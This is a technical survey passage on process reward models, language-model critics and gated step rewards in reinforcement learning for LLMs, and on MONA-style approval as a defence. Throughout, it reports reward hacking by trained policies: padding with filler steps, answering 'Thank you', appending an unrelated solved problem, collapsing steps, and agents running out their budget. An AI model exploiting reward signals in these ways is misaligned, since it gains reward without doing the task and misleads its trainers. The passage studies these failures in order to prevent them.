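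The policy had learned to write many short, useless steps. In one answer to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the last steps were each a single word or symbol. The PRM scored these steps at only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but every one added to the total, which reached 146. The PRM's hard Monte Carlo training labels may have contributed, because they mark a filler step as correct when it follows sound work and leaves the chance of success unchanged, as it usually does.

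Negative scores for bad steps do not solve the problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and examined how summing its scores assigns credit to steps. Suppose a solution has two planning steps that score 0.8 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −0.6. The returns from the three steps are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6, so training makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely. If the policy stops after planning, the returns from the two planning steps rise to 1.6 and 0.8, so the policy gets a higher return by not attempting the calculation.

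Cheng and colleagues saw this happen. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, a policy wrote seven headings about which identities to apply and never calculated anything. Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

### Taking the lowest score

Their alternative, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. If step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is

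$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

In the example, all three steps get −0.6. A fourth step, written after the mistake, would get zero if it scored higher than −0.6. The lowest step score is also commonly used when a PRM picks the best of several finished solutions, so PURE trains the policy on a quantity that already works for selection.

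The implementation keeps the usual summing code and changes only the scores that go into it:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

With T = 0.1, almost all the weight falls on the worst step, so the sum is close to the minimum and extra steps can no longer raise it much. However, PURE loses most of the credit assignment, because the two sound planning steps get the same −0.6 as the mistake. It can still grade wrong answers by how bad their worst step is, and it does not require the correct answer.

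The table shows average accuracy in percent on the five benchmarks. The mixed setup used the PRM on all of the roughly 8,000 problems and the outcome reward on a random tenth of them.

| Policy | Before training | Outcome reward only | PRM only | PRM plus 10% outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

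The runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps as the runs with the outcome reward to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. Nearly all of the gain over the outcome reward behind the 53.3 in the last row comes from a single small test, AMC 2023, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four benchmarks, the average is 46.0, compared with 45.3 for the outcome reward. For the two other policies, the mixed setup stays about 3.5 points ahead without AMC 2023. Cheng and colleagues report the best saved model from each run, which inflates the scores of all the trained models.

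The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but did not stop it. With the PRM alone, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model began to fail at training step 270, and Cheng and colleagues saw the same failure in all their PRM-only experiments. The policies answered "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. The PRM scores each step without seeing whether anything follows, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical mistake. The minimum rule also rewards stopping early, since a solution that ends after the two planning steps scores 0.8, compared with −0.6 for one that tries the calculation and fails.

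The baseline caused another kind of hacking. Cheng and colleagues first subtracted the average step reward of the other attempts from each step's reward, which penalised solutions with more steps. Blank lines separated the steps, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and wrote each solution as one very long step. They fixed this by computing the baseline per token.

Adding the outcome reward on 10% of problems kept training stable in the main experiments, but Gadetsky and colleagues later used PURE with the same share to test uPRM and still saw policies collapse. Verifier errors can also cause collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the policy began to write long, repetitive answers that the verifier accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these answers a reward of zero helped little, because the policy began to repeat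 itself in near-synonyms that the repetition check missed.

### Capping scores and taking differences

Gao and colleagues proposed two other repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r'_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.2 gets −0.3. Filler steps can't get a positive reward, but a shorter solution has fewer steps that could be penalized.

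*Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the outcome reward. The later scores cancel, so the return from any step k before the last is its score r<sub>k</sub> plus the outcome reward, however many steps follow.

The guarantee of potential-based shaping does not apply here, despite the resemblance, because the step rewards add up to the score of the first step, which the policy can influence. There is also still an incentive to delay finishing. A filler step that scores 0.9 has a return of 0.9 plus the outcome reward, whereas finishing at once earns only the outcome reward. Applying Clip first removes this incentive because no score is then above zero.

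That may be why the combination worked best. It reached 31.4% on the mathematics test, compared with 30.3% for Clip, 30.7% for Delta and 30.6% for the outcome reward alone. The combination avoided the 19-point loss seen with raw PRM scores, but on this model it improved on the outcome reward alone by less than one point.

### Labels by vote, and four ways to use them

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) labelled the steps of solutions automatically. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter model then checked each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, and each step received the label that most of the checks gave it. This majority label matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of the 788 steps they labelled, compared with 76% for the label from a single check.

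For each solution, they selected one written check that matched the vote on every step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write such checks. The resulting PRM writes an assessment of each step, then gives a verdict on the whole answer. It scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.2 for a PRM trained on labels from a checker that was given the correct answer. That checker tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right.

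They then tried four ways of turning the judgements into a training signal for a 7-billion-parameter policy. In the table, y is 1 if the PRM accepts the whole answer and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of approved steps out of n. Accuracy is the average on three benchmarks. The ordinary outcome reward reached 38% on this measure.

| Method | Signal | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
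| Verdict only | y, with the same advantage for every token | 41.1% | Appending a solved problem |
| Verdict and step average | 0.4·k/n + 0.6·y | Lowest of the four | Padding with extra steps |
| Selective advantage | Advantage from y, set to zero where it conflicts with the judgement of the step | 44.0% | Padding with extra steps |
| Blended advantage | 0.8 of the advantage from y, plus 0.2 of an advantage from steps worth ±1/n each | 41.2% | Writing everything as one step |

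The study's best-known result is an average of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training with correct answers. It comes from the verdict-only method, in which the step judgements affect the reward only through the final verdict. The PRM therefore graded whole answers, and the gain is not evidence for step-level credit.

The gain appears on all six benchmarks, but it depends on the PRM writing out its reasons before each judgement. A version without reasons reached only 44.1%, even though it was slightly better at finding mistakes. Rahman and colleagues do not establish why training with a PRM can beat training with the correct answers. The PRM may reject lucky guesses that an answer check accepts.

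Voting was much less reliable as a direct reward. Rewarding the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers at first produced accuracy similar to that from the ordinary outcome reward. After 150 steps, accuracy collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Appended problems and padded steps

The verdict-only method failed completely until Rahman and colleagues added format rules. In one problem, the task was to find how many minutes a woman's nine-kilometre walk takes, including a coffee stop. The correct answer is 204. The policy answered 2.5, then solved an unrelated problem by multiplying a small matrix by −½. The PRM gave the response the full reward of 1.0, apparently because it judged the matrix problem. Training rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy fell to nearly zero. The format rules required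 exactly one marked answer with nothing after it.

Padding is harder to rule out with a format check. In one problem, the policy had to find all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97, and add them up. After 80 training steps, it reached the correct answer, 70, in 19 reasoning steps. After 270 training steps, it took 39. The policy added steps by stating separately that 17 and 97 are numbers in base b, and by splitting simple algebra into several lines.

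Under the reward 0.4·k/n + 0.6·y, a policy can earn more for a wrong answer by padding it with trivial but correct steps. A wrong answer with 3 good steps out of 5 earns 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Adding 15 such steps makes it 18 good steps out of 20 and raises the reward to 0.36, even though the two mistakes and the wrong answer remain. In a group with only these two rollouts, GRPO's normalization turns the 0.12 difference into advantages of +1 for the padded rollout and −1 for the other.

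Selective advantage led to padding for a different reason. The PRM judged very long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps as wrong, so the method had few misjudged steps to correct.

The blended method pushed the policy the other way, toward fewer steps. In a solution with 20 correct steps, each step receives a reward of 1/20, but a correct solution written as a single step receives the full reward of 1 for that step. Because the method compares steps across the whole group, the single step's reward is high relative to the others. A training method that favors either more or fewer steps therefore needs a separate rule for what counts as a step, or a penalty on unusual numbers of steps.

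### Subtracting the average score

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, propose a correction with a mathematical guarantee. It subtracts the average step score of a rollout from each of its step scores:

$$F'_t=F_t-\bar F$$

The adjusted scores always sum to zero, so without discounting, every rollout's total reward equals its outcome reward. Padding a rollout or stopping early cannot change that total.

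They checked the method on VersaPRM, a dataset with about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. Each step is labeled +1 or −1, and each solution's final answer is either right or wrong. For each question, they identified the solutions with the highest total reward. The table gives percentages of all solutions.

| Reward | Right answer, highest total | Right answer, lower total | Wrong answer, highest total | Wrong answer, lower total |
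|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw step scores added | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| Average subtracted | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| Action-dependent correction | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

With raw scores, about 30% of the solutions with the highest total had a wrong answer (3.2 out of 10.6). The 44.8% in the same row is less worrying, because many of those right answers probably scored lower than other right answers with more approved steps. The action-dependent correction is a version of the method that Forbes and colleagues tested earlier on Montezuma's Revenge. It adjusts the scores only as much as needed to keep right answers scoring highest.

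Subtracting the average guarantees a perfect result algebraically, because the total then equals the outcome reward, which ranks right answers first. Forbes and colleagues did not train a model, so the table does not show how a policy would learn from the adjusted scores.

This depends on how the trainer assigns credit. Under standard GRPO the adjusted scores cancel, as a potential's do, so the trainer has to credit each step with its own return, sometimes called the reward-to-go. The adjusted scores from step t onward add up to

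$$(t-1)\,\bar F-\sum_{i<t}F_i$$

The earlier scores are already fixed when the policy chooses step t, but the average also includes the scores of step t and all later steps. A step with a higher score therefore still increases its own return. With a true potential, the corresponding term would be only a baseline.

The difference can be large enough to favour a wrong answer. Suppose a solution starts with two steps that score +1 each, and the policy then chooses between two final steps:

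| Final step | PRM score | Adjusted scores | Outcome reward | Total reward | Return from the final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | −1 | +0.67, +0.67, −1.33 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Wrong answer | +1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals rank the right answer first, as guaranteed, but an update based on the returns from the final step makes the wrong answer more likely. A correct ranking of complete solutions therefore doesn't ensure that training moves in the right direction.

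An older conversion avoids this problem. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) leaves the added rewards unchanged until the last step, then subtracts their sum. Without discounting, the net effect is to subtract the rewards added before step t from the return at step t, and the current action cannot influence those earlier rewards. Under full returns, the conversion therefore acts only as a baseline, as a true potential does. The proof requires that no added reward depends on later actions, and subtracting a rollout's average breaks this condition.

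### Rewarding good steps only when the answer is right

A simpler way to protect the outcome reward is to reward good steps only if the final answer is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the verifier this priority because a PRM is a learned model and can be biased or badly calibrated. The table compares the total reward from step scores under this rule and the others for the earlier example, whose steps score 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6. It assumes that the solution never reaches a correct answer.

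| Rule | Original solution | With a filler step that scores 0.8 | Stopping after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Clip, threshold 0.5 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average subtracted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid only for a correct answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum and Clip prevent padding but reward stopping early, so they need an outcome reward large enough to make finishing worthwhile. The last rule rewards neither padding nor stopping early. Unlike subtracting the average, it also lets the PRM have an effect under GRPO, because correct solutions can still receive different rewards.

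*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a run in which rewards for good behaviour were simply added to the reward for correctness. At training step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The guide argues that changing the weights only moves the problem, because the policy can still collect the other rewards without a correct answer. Trainers can also fade out the step reward, but the gate applies from the first update.

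Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, compared versions with and without the gate. Their policy had to prove mathematical claims, and a language model judged both whether each proof was correct and how good the reasoning was, on a scale from 1 to 5. A correct proof with quality p earned

$$0.6+0.4\cdot\min(1,\,p/4)$$

and an incorrect one earned nothing. This version solved 45.7% of the test problems. A softer gate that left some reward for incorrect proofs solved 41.3%, and simply adding the two scores solved 39.1%. Without the gate, 34% of the incorrect proofs had a quality score of at least 3.

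The differences in accuracy are weak evidence, because only 46 problems remained for testing and the three versions solved about 21, 19 and 18 of them. The high scores for incorrect proofs are more convincing, since they show how often the judge would have rewarded plausible but invalid reasoning.

A gate does not guarantee that the most accurate policy earns the most. In *StructReward* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images and text, a correct answer alone is worth 0.25 and matching the reference steps adds at most 0.75, leaving aside small terms for format and consistency. A policy that is right 30% of the time and always matches the steps therefore averages 0.30, while one that is right 90% of the time but never matches them averages 0.225. In H²R, a correct proof earns between 0.7 and 1, so good reasoning can make up for only a much smaller loss of accuracy.

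If the bonus is the share of approved steps, the policy can still increase its reward for a correct solution with a few doubtful steps by padding it with trivial ones. Using the lowest step score as the bonus would avoid this, and the gate would remove the incentive to stop early.

*HaPRL* (2026) trains an agent that searches for visual evidence, and multiplies its outcome reward by a process score. The process judge scores only the successful rollouts, which saves compute. Its scores can distinguish a well-supported answer from a lucky guess, so GRPO can learn from the differences in score even when every rollout in a group succeeds.

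If every rollout fails, all the gated rewards are zero, just as with the outcome reward alone. Gating therefore suits a policy that already succeeds fairly often but makes mistakes in its reasoning.

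## Using a general language model as critic

A *language-model critic* is a general language model that the trainer prompts to judge parts of each rollout. It doesn't need the separate training that a PRM does, or the step labels that a PRM often needs. ScalePRM also wrote out its judgements, but only after Rahman and colleagues had trained it to do so. The trainer can change what counts as a good step by editing the critic's prompt, but the policy can still learn to exploit the critic.

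### From a comment to a number

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, introduced an early version called RELC. In one experiment, a policy continued the opening words of a film review, and a separate classifier scored how positive the finished text was. Each update worked as follows:

1. The critic receives a description of the task, three worked examples and the policy's text.
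2. The prompt asks for the shortest spans that express positive or negative sentiment.
3. A program gives each token in a positive span +1, each token in a negative span −1 and every other token 0.
4. The program multiplies these numbers by 0.2 and adds the classifier's score, with a weight of 1, at the last token.
5. PPO trains the policy on the combined rewards.

Suppose the policy writes "I didn't enjoy the book because the story was quite boring" and the classifier scores it −2. The critic should mark "didn't enjoy" and "quite boring". If each word is one token, these four words get −0.2 each, and "boring", the final token, also gets the −2. The total reward is −2.8, and words like "book" and "because" get no penalty of their own.

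These span rewards change the objective. Ten tokens marked as positive would cancel a classifier score of −2. RELC's texts had at most 20 new tokens, which kept this effect small, but an agent's rollout can be thousands of times longer.

With GPT-2 Large as the policy and GPT-3.5 as the critic, 59.06% of continuations of negative prompts were positive, compared with 43.13% for PPO without the critic. The PPO figure comes from an earlier publication, and both GPT models are now very old. In another experiment, Llama 2 served as both policy and critic and learned to avoid toxic language. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell to 3.7%, compared with 12.5% for PPO alone.

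Cao and colleagues tested whether the critic's choice of tokens mattered by assigning rewards to the same share of tokens at random, which did not improve learning. But random assignment also broke the link between how toxic a text was and how many of its tokens lost reward. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of finding the right words from that of having a second score for the whole text. The second explanation is plausible because training on the critic's rewards alone also beat training on the toxicity score alone.

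### Reading the score from the probabilities

A critic can also grade a rollout against a list of criteria. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common form in which the critic answers "True" or "False" for each criterion, and each "True" adds that criterion's weight to the score. These grades are easy to compute but coarse, so a critic often gives two different rollouts the same score.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, get a finer score from the same kind of model. They ask it for a grade on a 20-point scale, with a letter for each point, and read the probability it assigns to each letter. The score is the average grade weighted by these probabilities. If the model gives 60% to grade 15 and 40% to grade 16, the score is 15.4; with 90% and 10%, it is 15.1. An ordinary judge would report 15 in both cases. The method can also average over repeated evaluations and separate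 criteria.

On pairs of rollouts from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a single evaluation by an ordinary judge ended in a tie 26.7% of the time. The probability-based score produced no ties and ranked the successful rollout higher in 74.7% of pairs.

Breaking ties can also introduce mistakes. For one pair of attempts to speed up a database query, the ordinary judge on a five-point scale gave both attempts the same score 88 times in 100 and ranked the correct one higher the other 12 times. The probability-based score ranked them correctly 69 times and wrongly 31 times on the same scale, and correctly 77 times and wrongly 23 times on a 20-point scale. This is better on balance, but under GRPO a wrong ranking reinforces the worse rollout, whereas a tie gives no signal about the difference between the two.

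Kwok and colleagues used the score to train policies in two settings. In the first, a simulated robot learned one task from the LIBERO benchmark. After each rollout, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model estimated the robot's progress three times from ten images, and the trainer added the result, a number between 0 and 1, to the reward. The robot reached a given success rate about 1.8 times as fast as with the sparse reward alone. Averaged over five runs, its final success rate was 0.76, compared with 0.69 without the score.

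By default, only successful rollouts received the progress reward. This works like the gate on correct answers, because a robot can't earn extra reward for apparent progress if it fails the task. But the trainer added the progress score itself rather than the change in score, which could favour, among successful rollouts, a robot that lingers near the goal over one that finishes at once.

In the second setting, Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics with GRPO. The critic compared the reasoning in the attempts at each problem, and the trainer added the resulting preference score to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.1. This reduced the training steps needed to reach a given accuracy by only about 10%. Neither experiment involved an agent that makes many tool calls.

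A weight of 0.1 may limit the critic's influence less than it appears to. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can enlarge noise in the critic's scores, as it enlarged Wang's small bonus for prediction accuracy. For this reason, *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents with a judge that grades their final answers, subtracts the mean but skips the division.

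### When the policy judges itself

The easiest critic to set up is the policy itself. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed MISE, which uses the policy this way, in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*. Their main test was a text game in which an agent explores a house, finds ingredients and cooks a meal from a recipe, in at most 20 steps.

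After each rollout, the model reads all its actions and their results and labels each action "Good" (+1) or "Bad" (−1). With hindsight, it can label picking up a knife "Good" because a later step needed one. The reward for each action is the average of this value and a number based on the game's score.

Left alone, the model judged itself badly. LLaMA3-8B labelled 81% of its *inventory* actions as good, although these only list what the agent is carrying. Training on its labels raised the share of such actions from 8.5% to 24.3%. MISE therefore adds a calibration reward for the labels:

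$$r_C=2\cdot\mathrm{clip}(1.2-2\,|p-q|,\,0,\,1)-1$$

Here p is the share of the maximum game score that the agent earned, and q is the share of its actions that it labelled good. The agent gets +1 if p and q differ by at most 0.1, and −1 if they differ by 0.6 or more. An agent that earns 30% of the score and labels 70% of its actions good gets −0.2. With this reward, inventory actions fell to 14.3%.

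The table shows how often the labels agreed with human labels on 764 actions, and how much of the task the agents completed in unseen games.

| Training of LLaMA3-8B | Agreement with human labels | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 17.2% |
| PPO with the game's score | 68.1% | 24.5% |
| With its own labels, uncalibrated | 65.9% | 25.6% |
| MISE | 72.3% | 28.9% |
| With random labels | 64.2% | 19.0% |
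| With reversed labels | 57.9% | 0.2% |

Calibration accounts for most of the gain over PPO on this game. MISE also did better than PPO on unseen tasks in two other environments, a simulated science lab and WebShop. On unseen tasks across the three environments, LLaMA3-8B with MISE averaged 30.5%, compared with 38.3% for GPT-4o, an older and much larger model. Yao and colleagues describe the trained models as comparable to GPT-4o, but they are referring to results on the validation games, which they also used for training.

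The calibration reward depends only on how many actions the model labels good, not on which ones. It can also penalize accurate labels. If nine out of ten actions are good but the last mistake leaves the score at zero, labelling them correctly receives −1. This trains the model to label the nine good actions bad, which brings back the credit assignment problem that the labels are meant to solve. The cooking game gives points for subgoals, so this probably happens less there than in the online shop, where an unfinished exchange scores zero.

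The name MISE comes from a theoretical argument about a hypothetical policy that can see the rest of the rollout. The argument splits the distance between this policy and the real one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, into two terms. The first is the mutual information between an action and what follows, meaning how much each reveals about the other. The second can include the critic's biases, which is the argument for calibration. But the divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and the proof that training on the labels minimises it uses the opposite order from the split. The case for calibration therefore rests on the experiments.

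### A video editor that stopped finishing its work

In October 2026, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested a critic on much longer rollouts. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, using 716 tasks from 43 films for training and 81 tasks from six other films for testing. There were four types of task:

- **Content Selection:** choose the shots that fit a written description from 21 to 36 candidates.
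- **Narrative Sequencing:** put shuffled shots in order.
- **Rough Cut:** choose where each shot starts and ends.
- **Fine Cut:** add dialogue, music and transitions to a finished sequence of pictures, and render the video.

The outcome score depends only on the finished work. For the first two types, a program compares the work with the real trailer. For Rough Cut, the score combines such a comparison with grades from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for Fine Cut, the score consists entirely of Gemini's grades.

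A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, served as the critic. It judged ten turns at a time and gave each turn +1 for new relevant information or real progress, 0 for routine work, or −1 for a mistake or clear repetition. It could also abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The trainer averaged three such judgements and combined them with the outcome:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

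The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage of rollout i. The second compares the critic's score for turn t with its scores for the same turn number in the other rollouts of that task. The weight λ was 0.5 for all 50 updates of one policy. For another, it was 0.5 for 20 updates and fell to zero over the next ten, after which training used only the outcome.

| Task type | Turns before training | Before training | Outcome only | Critic, fixed weight | Critic, decayed weight |
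|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 22 | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 15 | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 22 | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 87 | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 42 | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

(The 0.46 follows from the overall score and the other three.) With a fixed weight, the critic helped on Fine Cut and hurt everywhere else. On Content Selection, the policy scored 0.482, barely more than the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every shot.

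The critic's average score kept rising throughout the fixed-weight run, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The policy had learned to inspect more images and reason at greater length, as the critic's rules were meant to encourage, but it had not learned when to stop. In the final tests, it made 166 tool calls per rollout, compared with 52 for the policy trained on the outcome alone. It also ran out of turns or text in 44.1% of rollouts, compared with 0.3%, and missing or invalid work scores zero.

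Zhao and colleagues suggest that the policy overused good habits until it exhausted its budget. A more specific cause is probably the way the formula normalizes the critic's scores across rollouts at each turn. Suppose eight rollouts reach turn 30. Seven inspect another clip and receive +1, while the eighth submits its work and receives 0 because the critic counts this as routine. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.35, so the critic's term for submitting is −2.5, or −1.2 after weighting. If the submitted work is of average quality for the group, its outcome advantage is zero, so the update makes stopping at turn 30 less likely. This penalty grows as stopping becomes rarer.

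The rule against repetition was too narrow to prevent this. It applied only when the agent ran exactly the same command and got the same result three turns in a row, so small variations did not trigger it.

Between updates 20 and 30, the decayed weight at update u was

$$\lambda=0.5\left(1-\frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

This falls quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. The resulting policy ran out of budget in only 6.2% of rollouts. It still inspected 130 images per rollout, compared with 84 for the policy trained on the outcome alone, so it kept some of the behavior the critic had encouraged.

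Almost 90% of its overall improvement over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut. This may be because long rollouts mix good and bad turns, which a single outcome score can't separate. In the untrained model's Fine Cut rollouts, the critic rated 17% of turns as good and 36% as bad, compared with 55% and 9% in Content Selection.

The evidence comes from one training run per method. The researchers chose the decay schedule after seeing the fixed-weight run fail, and started the decayed run from its checkpoint at update 20. They did not test a smaller constant weight, or compare the decayed policy with the fixed-weight one at an earlier checkpoint. The separate outcome judge makes the Fine Cut gain more convincing, but both judges are Gemini models and may share preferences. More detailed feedback did not guarantee success either, as the study's two self-distillation runs scored only 0.277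 and 0.044 overall.

### What the critic should see

RELC's critic can receive the outcome reward as well as the text. In an experiment on summaries, its prompt included the summary's score and an instruction to mark fewer flaws when the score was high. This keeps the two rewards aligned, but part of the critic's reward then just repeats the outcome reward.

*Orchard* (2026) takes the opposite approach for programming agents. Its critic scores seven aspects of how the agent worked, as independently as possible of whether the final tests passed. A program can pass the tests through a lucky fix, and a critic given the passing result may score the agent's work too generously. A similar problem appeared in ScalePRM when a checker was given the correct answers.

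Showing the critic the outcome helps when the outcome is reliable and the critic only has to find the steps that caused it. If the critic has to catch faults that the outcome doesn't reflect, it should judge the steps without seeing the outcome.

Another option is to give the critic a reference solution, as *ExpRL* (2026) does. *ExpRL* instructs the critic to verify the policy's reasoning, not to solve the problem. The critic must not fill gaps or correct mistakes for the policy.

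The trainer also has to decide how much of the rollout the critic can read. Later results can show that an action was wasted, such as trying to open a door that is already open. When MISE trained an agent that had first learned from demonstrations, such attempts fell from 909 to 665 in the test games. The video-editing critic could see later turns in its ten-turn window, but it was instructed to cite only evidence available by the turn it was judging. It did not see the policy's private reasoning, so arguments written there couldn't raise the policy's score.

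### How many votes, and from which model

Repeated evaluations reduce random errors but not shared biases. On Terminal-Bench, averaging 16 evaluations raised the accuracy of Kwok and colleagues' score from 74.7% to 77.5%. Combining separate scores for the task requirements, the final output and signs of errors reached 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone. One evaluation based on the critic's token probabilities was about as accurate as 16 ordinary ones, so it makes sense to use those probabilities, if they are available, before adding more evaluations.

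Majority voting can make a bias worse. Suppose a critic approves a useless inventory action 81% of the time, independently on each vote. A majority of three votes would then approve it about 90% of the time. Requiring a unanimous vote would lower this to 53%, but would also reject more good actions. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes ZeroGUI, a system that requires unanimous votes to reduce false approvals. Requiring unanimity is useful when a false approval does more harm than a missed success.

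A more direct remedy is to use a stronger critic. In the cooking game, GPT-4o's labels agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the untrained LLaMA3-8B. Token probabilities aren't available for some of the strongest models, but a trainer can pass their written reasoning to another model for which they are. When GPT-5.5 wrote the reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the score, a single evaluation was right 80.1% of the time on Terminal-Bench pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own grades.

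The model that judges steps should not also measure the outcome, or the policy may raise both scores by exploiting the same weakness. Other defences make the critic less predictable. *AgentTune* (2026) describes a toolkit that picks the judge's prompt at random for each call, so the policy can't adapt to one wording. The toolkit also caps the score at 0.2 if an answer shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved, though copying a few words would get round this rule.

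A fixed critic may also become less useful as the policy improves. Cao and colleagues suggest training the critic further, and the survey describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the current policy's rollouts. Updating the critic exposes it to the policy's new behaviour, but loses the advantage of using a model that needs no training.

### When to stop using it, and what it costs

The video-editing results suggest using a critic mainly to establish useful habits, then relying on the outcome reward to determine how far the policy takes them. On other tasks, it is better to start reducing the critic's weight when critic scores keep rising while held-out task scores stall, or when a growing share of rollouts go unfinished, than at a fixed point such as update 20. The policy should already succeed sometimes by the time the critic's weight reaches zero, or training will again have no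 signal.

Stopping early also saves money on critic calls, which increase if the critic encourages extra turns. In the video-editing setup, each update used 128 rollouts. A 45-turn rollout needed five windows with three votes each, or 15 critic calls, so each update needed about 1,900 calls. When the fixed-weight policy's rollouts grew to about 80 turns, the number rose to about 3,100.

MISE avoids paying for an outside model, but it took about 48 hours to train on the cooking game, compared with 28 for PPO. Extra computation can be worthwhile if the policy learns faster. When Llama 2 was both policy and critic, RELC reached lower toxicity than PPO with the same total computation.

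Waiting for an outside service to respond can be a bigger problem than the computation. *AgentTune* advises against calling such a service for every rollout during GRPO training, because the delay is large and the signal improves little. It reserves the large judge for evaluation and offers a compact text classifier for training. The classifier is faster, but it is also a trained reward model, so the trainer has to test it for the same kinds of exploitation as a PRM.

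## Rewarding each step only for an overseer's approval

The step scores described so far were meant to speed up learning, but many of them created new ways to hack the reward. Some safety researchers instead recommend step-level feedback as a way to prevent reward hacking. Their argument holds only if the trainer also changes how the reward for one step counts toward other steps.

### Supervising the process

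Ought's essay *The spectrum* (2022) compares two ways to train a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns on its decisions, so it favours actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns to take actions that a human supervisor judges to be good in advance, after evaluating them carefully.

Ought gives two reasons to prefer rewarding a system's reasoning over rewarding its final results. The results of a policy decision or a long-term forecast may take decades to arrive, but a supervisor can judge the reasoning now. And if training never uses measured results, it gives the system no incentive to tamper with the measurements. Ought concedes that training on final results can almost always do better on any single metric, and that this is how less structured systems outperformed more structured ones in image and language processing.

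A process reward model does not provide this protection by itself. If the trainer adds up rewards over the whole rollout, a step still gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible. The agent then learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final reward, even if it can only get that reward by cheating.

### Stopping later rewards from flowing back

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed that link. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the work comes from Google DeepMind. Ordinary training credits the action at step t with the full return, r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>t+2</sub> and so on. MONA replaces this with

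$$G_t^{\text{MONA}}=r_t+r_t^{A}$$

where r<sub>t</sub> is the immediate reward and r<sub>t</sub><sup>A</sup> is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero and adding the forecast. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only one whose steps the overseer expects to be useful.

The trainer cuts each rollout into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward and runs the usual policy-gradient update as if every step were a complete task. A step ends when the environment responds, so it can be a whole message or program. The trainer still uses the actual result to train the last step. Plain GRPO can't train steps separately, because it gives every step the advantage of the whole rollout.

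MONA resembles potential-based shaping, except that it doesn't count the later subtractions that would cancel an action's bonus. The overseer's forecasts therefore permanently change what the agent learns to do. If the forecasts equal the best achievable future reward, MONA finds the best policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecasts equal the future reward an expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

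### A plan that only pays later

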